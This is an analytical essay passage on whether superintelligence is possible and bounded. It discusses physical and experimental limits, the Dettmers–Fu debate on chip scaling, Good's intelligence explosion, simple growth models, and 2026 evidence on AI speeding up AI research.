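A machine with unlimited computing power would still have to learn about the world and act in it. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence: fundamental physics, complexity, logic, the pace of real events, the difficulty of manipulating matter, and ignorance. They add that these limits are rarely enough to tell whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "curing" ageing or restoring the preindustrial climate.

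Experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose a new drug requires four years of thought and then five years of observing patients. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in a day and a half, but this would only shorten the project from nine years to five. Running more trials at once would test more drugs, but it wouldn't shorten any single trial.

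According to Takahashi, a simulation may run faster than the real process when scientists already know the underlying physics and want to see how known parts behave together. A search for new properties of matter usually requires modelling in finer detail, which can take longer than the real events. A superintelligent machine's best option might be to choose experiments more carefully. If each trial takes the same time, a scientist who needs three trials to find a treatment will finish long before one who needs thirty.

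Measurements are also imprecise, which matters most in chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast remains useful for about d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) days. For example, in a simplified atmosphere where errors double every two days, forecasters might measure the temperature to within 0.01 degrees and consider a forecast useless once it is off by 10 degrees. The error can then grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or 20 days.

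If the forecasters' instruments were a thousand times as precise, the error would have to double ten more times before it spoiled the forecast, so the forecast would last 40 days. Another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 60. To forecast a particular day a year ahead, they would have to know the starting temperature to about 10^−54 degrees. That precision has no physical meaning, because temperature is an average over moving molecules, so no superintelligence could predict whether it will rain in this atmosphere on a particular day a year ahead.

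People face the same limit, though, and a machine could still forecast further ahead than they can. It could also predict many things without tracking the details. Li points out that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without following each particle, just as anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January in London. A machine that can keep intervening often doesn't need a long forecast. A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute ahead but stays upright by correcting each one as it happens.

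These limits therefore affect some abilities more than others. They hardly affect mathematics, which requires no measurements, so a machine can work as fast as its hardware allows. In medicine or economics, they could keep a machine's overall advantage over people much smaller than its advantage in speed.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Engineering problems may stop progress long before it reaches the physical limits. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued this in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He accuses people who expect superintelligence of treating computation as abstract, when every computation takes place in a physical object.

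Dettmers's main technical argument concerns memory. A chip has to move data to where it will be used, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. At two billion cycles a second, even light covers only 15 centimetres per cycle. Chips therefore keep a small, fast memory next to the processor and larger, slower ones further away. Smaller transistors have shrunk arithmetic circuits so much that most of a chip's area now goes to memory. He says engineers could easily fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the extra ones would sit idle for lack of data.

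He also thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most modern AI, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he argues, designers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 8, and then to 4, lets a chip process more numbers at a time, but this can't go on for long because each number needs at least one bit. He expected gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027, and scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data, to last one or two more years. Part of his reasoning is that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources.

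Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice president at Together AI, replied that chips have plenty of unused capacity. According to the summary of his argument in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and often less than 10% is used when models answer users. Better software, and hardware designed along with it, could recover much of the rest. Fu adds that current models don't reflect everything current hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips. The effects of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were not yet visible.

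Dettmers and Fu agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. The percentages are probably low partly because processors spend much of their time waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. The two disagree about how much of that waiting engineers can eliminate. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents were already useful for writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs. If so, AI can help recover some of the unused capacity.

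Fu's headroom is also limited, because raising use from 20% to 100% would multiply the available computing by only five, and no one will reach 100%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a fivefold increase equals roughly eight months of growth. Chips are also only one source of progress, which is a larger problem for Dettmers's argument. By the same estimates, better hardware multiplies effective computing by about 1.5 a year and better algorithms multiply it by about three, and a better algorithm can run on an old chip.

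Dettmers suggested in 2025 that Google's Gemini model might mark the start of a plateau. The mathematical results of 2026, including the Navier-Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues cite, are strong evidence that AI had not reached one. His forecast about hardware is harder to judge, since it extends to the end of 2027. But even if he is right about GPUs, Takahashi estimates that the switching energy of ordinary chips is still thousands of times the Landauer limit. Lloyd called the steady improvement of computers "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and if that improvement ends, the reason could also be a limit of human ingenuity rather than of physics.

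Dettmers also argues from biology that human brains could not have grown any larger, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply a bigger brain for both herself and her baby. If this is correct, it supports the case for machines, since digestion limited human intelligence and a data centre has other limits, such as the price of electricity.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Dettmers says true AGI would also have to do physical work, and he expects robots to remain limited because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. Someone who accepts that requirement could still expect machines to outperform people at mathematics, programming and planning. In arguing against superintelligence, Dettmers mainly objects to the idea that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. A machine could far exceed human level without doing that, and even if chips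 stopped improving, people could still build more of them.

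## Whether intelligence can grow without bound

Dettmers objects to the idea of a machine that keeps improving itself without limit, which grew out of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

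Negarestani's complaint about structure doesn't fit Good well. Good thought that building the machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, and he proposed a theory of how the brain represents meaning and memory. But his argument that each machine could design a better one doesn't use that theory. The argument also has a gap at the start. A large team might build the first ultraintelligent machine, but his definition of "ultraintelligent" only requires the machine to surpass each person individually, so the machine could meet it and still be a worse designer than the team.

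Good predicted only that machines would leave people far behind. The word "unbounded" appears in later versions of the prediction. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, summarises the writer Vernor Vinge and others as expecting "an unbounded series of recursive improvements". Such a series can continue forever while intelligence stays below a fixed level, as in Chalmers's example of ever-smaller gains.

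### A simple model of self-improvement

A short equation captures Good's idea:

dI/dt = c × I^p.

Here I is the intelligence of the best available designer, on some scale where it starts at 1, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how much a rise in intelligence speeds up further improvement. The table uses c = 0.1 a year.

| | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Years taken by the first three doublings |
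|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 |

When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1.5, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

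Intelligence has no upper limit in any of these cases. Even with p at 0.5, it passes 1,000 after about 612 years and a million after about 20,000 years. But this result comes from the form of the equation, which contains nothing that could stop the growth.

Now suppose we multiply the right-hand side by (1 − I/1,000), so that growth slows as intelligence approaches a ceiling of 1,000. Intelligence then levels off just below 1,000 in all three cases. It reaches 900 after about 1,130 years when p is 0.5, 91 years when p is 1, and 20.5 years when p is 1.5. The exponent affects how soon intelligence approaches the ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

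An infinite answer in a model of something physical is therefore a sign that the model leaves out a constraint. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives an example from 1960, when researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and the curve reached infinity by 2026. Population grew very fast, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

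The exponent also depends on how people measure intelligence. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which changes p from 1 to 0 without changing anything about the machines. On that scale, the hyperbolic case would still become infinite in year 20.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Good's argument shows at most that each machine can design a better one, not how much better. Chalmers adds the assumption about ratios from his formal argument, which he calls the proportionality thesis. This thesis is that a more intelligent designer is at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Each generation's percentage gain in intelligence is then at least as large as the one before, so if every generation takes the same time, growth is at least exponential. If smarter machines also work faster, the generations get shorter and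 growth could be hyperbolic.

Chalmers considers three structural obstacles, meaning ways in which the range of possible minds might prevent an explosion:

- **A limit near human level.** In the model, this would be a ceiling only slightly above 1.
- **Failure to take off.** More intelligent systems might be possible but beyond people's ability to design. Suppose the best machine people could build was 90% as good a designer as they are, and the best it could build was 90% as good as itself. Each generation would be worse than the last.
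- **Diminishing returns.** Each machine might improve on its maker by less than its maker improved on the machine before.

He thinks a nearby limit is unlikely, for the reasons already given about evolution. He also argues against diminishing returns, saying that a 10% rise in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His evidence is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important.

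Thorstad has two good objections to this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many generations. Second, it equates intelligence with skill at design, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Chalmers can restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the example doesn't support it, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

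Walsh made a similar distinction in 2016. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not made them any better at improving neural networks, which people still had to do. That was correct then, but it is out of date now that language models write much of the code for their successors.

### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence and doubts only that their intelligence will then grow explosively. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Even doubling every two years, which is fast by most standards, would take 20 years to produce a thousandfold increase. Thorstad argues that explosive growth is so unusual that predicting it requires very strong evidence.

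Thorstad's best evidence against the idea that intelligence can grow without bound is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of discoveries and not from who is looking for them.

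The usual reply is that growth can still accelerate if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of capability makes the next 1% improvement 1.4 times as hard, but also lets AI do twice as much research. The improvement then takes about 70% as long, which is the p = 1.5 case in the table. If the difficulty doubles too, growth is exponential, and if it more than doubles, growth slows down.

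The dispute depends on how much more research a machine can do when it has more hardware, as one of Thorstad's own examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end this took 18 times as much research. The number of transistors rose about three millionfold over the same period, so if research effort had grown at the same rate, chip makers would have had far more of it than they needed. But people did the research, and a machine with twice the hardware may not do twice as much research.

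Thorstad argues that intelligence wouldn't grow without bound, because it grows much more slowly than computing power does. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

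This is a strong point against treating faster chips as proof of exploding intelligence. But whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, and a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. Nobody has shown that either the rating or the odds measures intelligence.

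Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI made nine-tenths of research work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, research would be only ten times as fast. That would rule out the infinite growth in the model, but it would still allow fifty years of progress in five. His remaining objection is that machines will run into physical limits, but the limits on computation seem to be very far above the brain's capacity.

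### What researchers have measured

The inputs to AI are the easiest part to measure, but Genewein and colleagues can't say how the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing translates into capability. Three more years at that rate would multiply effective computing by a thousand. Capability might also rise a thousandfold, or each year might add only as much capability as last year did.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could in principle cause hyperbolic growth. In finite systems, however, frictions usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, and the curve ends up S-shaped. Good training data may run short, although training on self-generated data may ease the shortage, and more capable models may need much more computing power. Current methods might also reach their limits by the end of the decade. Nobody knows when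 these frictions would start to matter, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that if capability I always grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite by a calculable date. For a = 0.1 and p = 1.5, the formula gives 20 years, as in the table. If p is 1 or less and the other factors stay bounded, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. To test which case applies, the paper proposes estimating p from records that companies already keep, such as power use and benchmark scores, by checking how much faster improvement gets as capability rises.

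The theorem takes p as given, and estimating p is difficult without an agreed scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. If the pace of improvement doubled while scores rose from 127 to 149, p would be about 4.3. If the scale's makers had subtracted 120 from every score, the scores would have risen from 7 to 29, and p would be about 0.5. Jafari and colleagues set zero at a reference point that researchers choose, so their estimates would have the same problem.

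The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend has a maximum. It measures how close a system's errors come to a minimum that no system can beat. A system gains one unit each time the ratio of its errors to that minimum falls by a factor of about 2.7. If the reference system makes 20 times the minimum error, a system that reached the minimum would be only three units above it. Capability could not become infinite on this scale, but its rate of growth might, and they count that as a singularity too.

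In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on a similar measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss shows how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a figure that also appears in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

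This matters because AI can search for better algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But the feedback may not be strong enough to sustain itself, since past progress came largely from people, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better data may also explain part of the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small-scale experiments with training methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

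Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since 2022. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Log perplexity can't go below zero, so no steady fall can last forever.

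The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

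One doubling of pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress also about doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that its progress was roughly linear before and after. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, so it might be the same improvement arriving later. On that reading, c doubled once at each company, but self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising as the models improved.

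*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three links. More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger. A doubling of pace also counts against the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would block progress almost immediately, though it could still slow progress later. One weak link could prevent an explosion. For example, if doubling capability quadrupled the research work, but quadrupling the work only doubled the total effort, the feedback would be much weaker than the fourfold increase in work suggests.

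### Speed and possibility

Evidence about growth bears much more on when superintelligence might arrive than on whether it is possible. Even if Thorstad is right to doubt an intelligence explosion, machines could still pass human level and keep improving at an ordinary pace. Walsh shares this doubt but expects people to build superhuman machines by "painfully" programming much of their ability themselves.

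Fast growth would not make intelligence unbounded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year, but calls this a naive extrapolation. If it proved correct, it would show that machines can far exceed people. But those machines would still have finite energy and memory, and the faster they improved, the sooner they would reach whatever limit there is.
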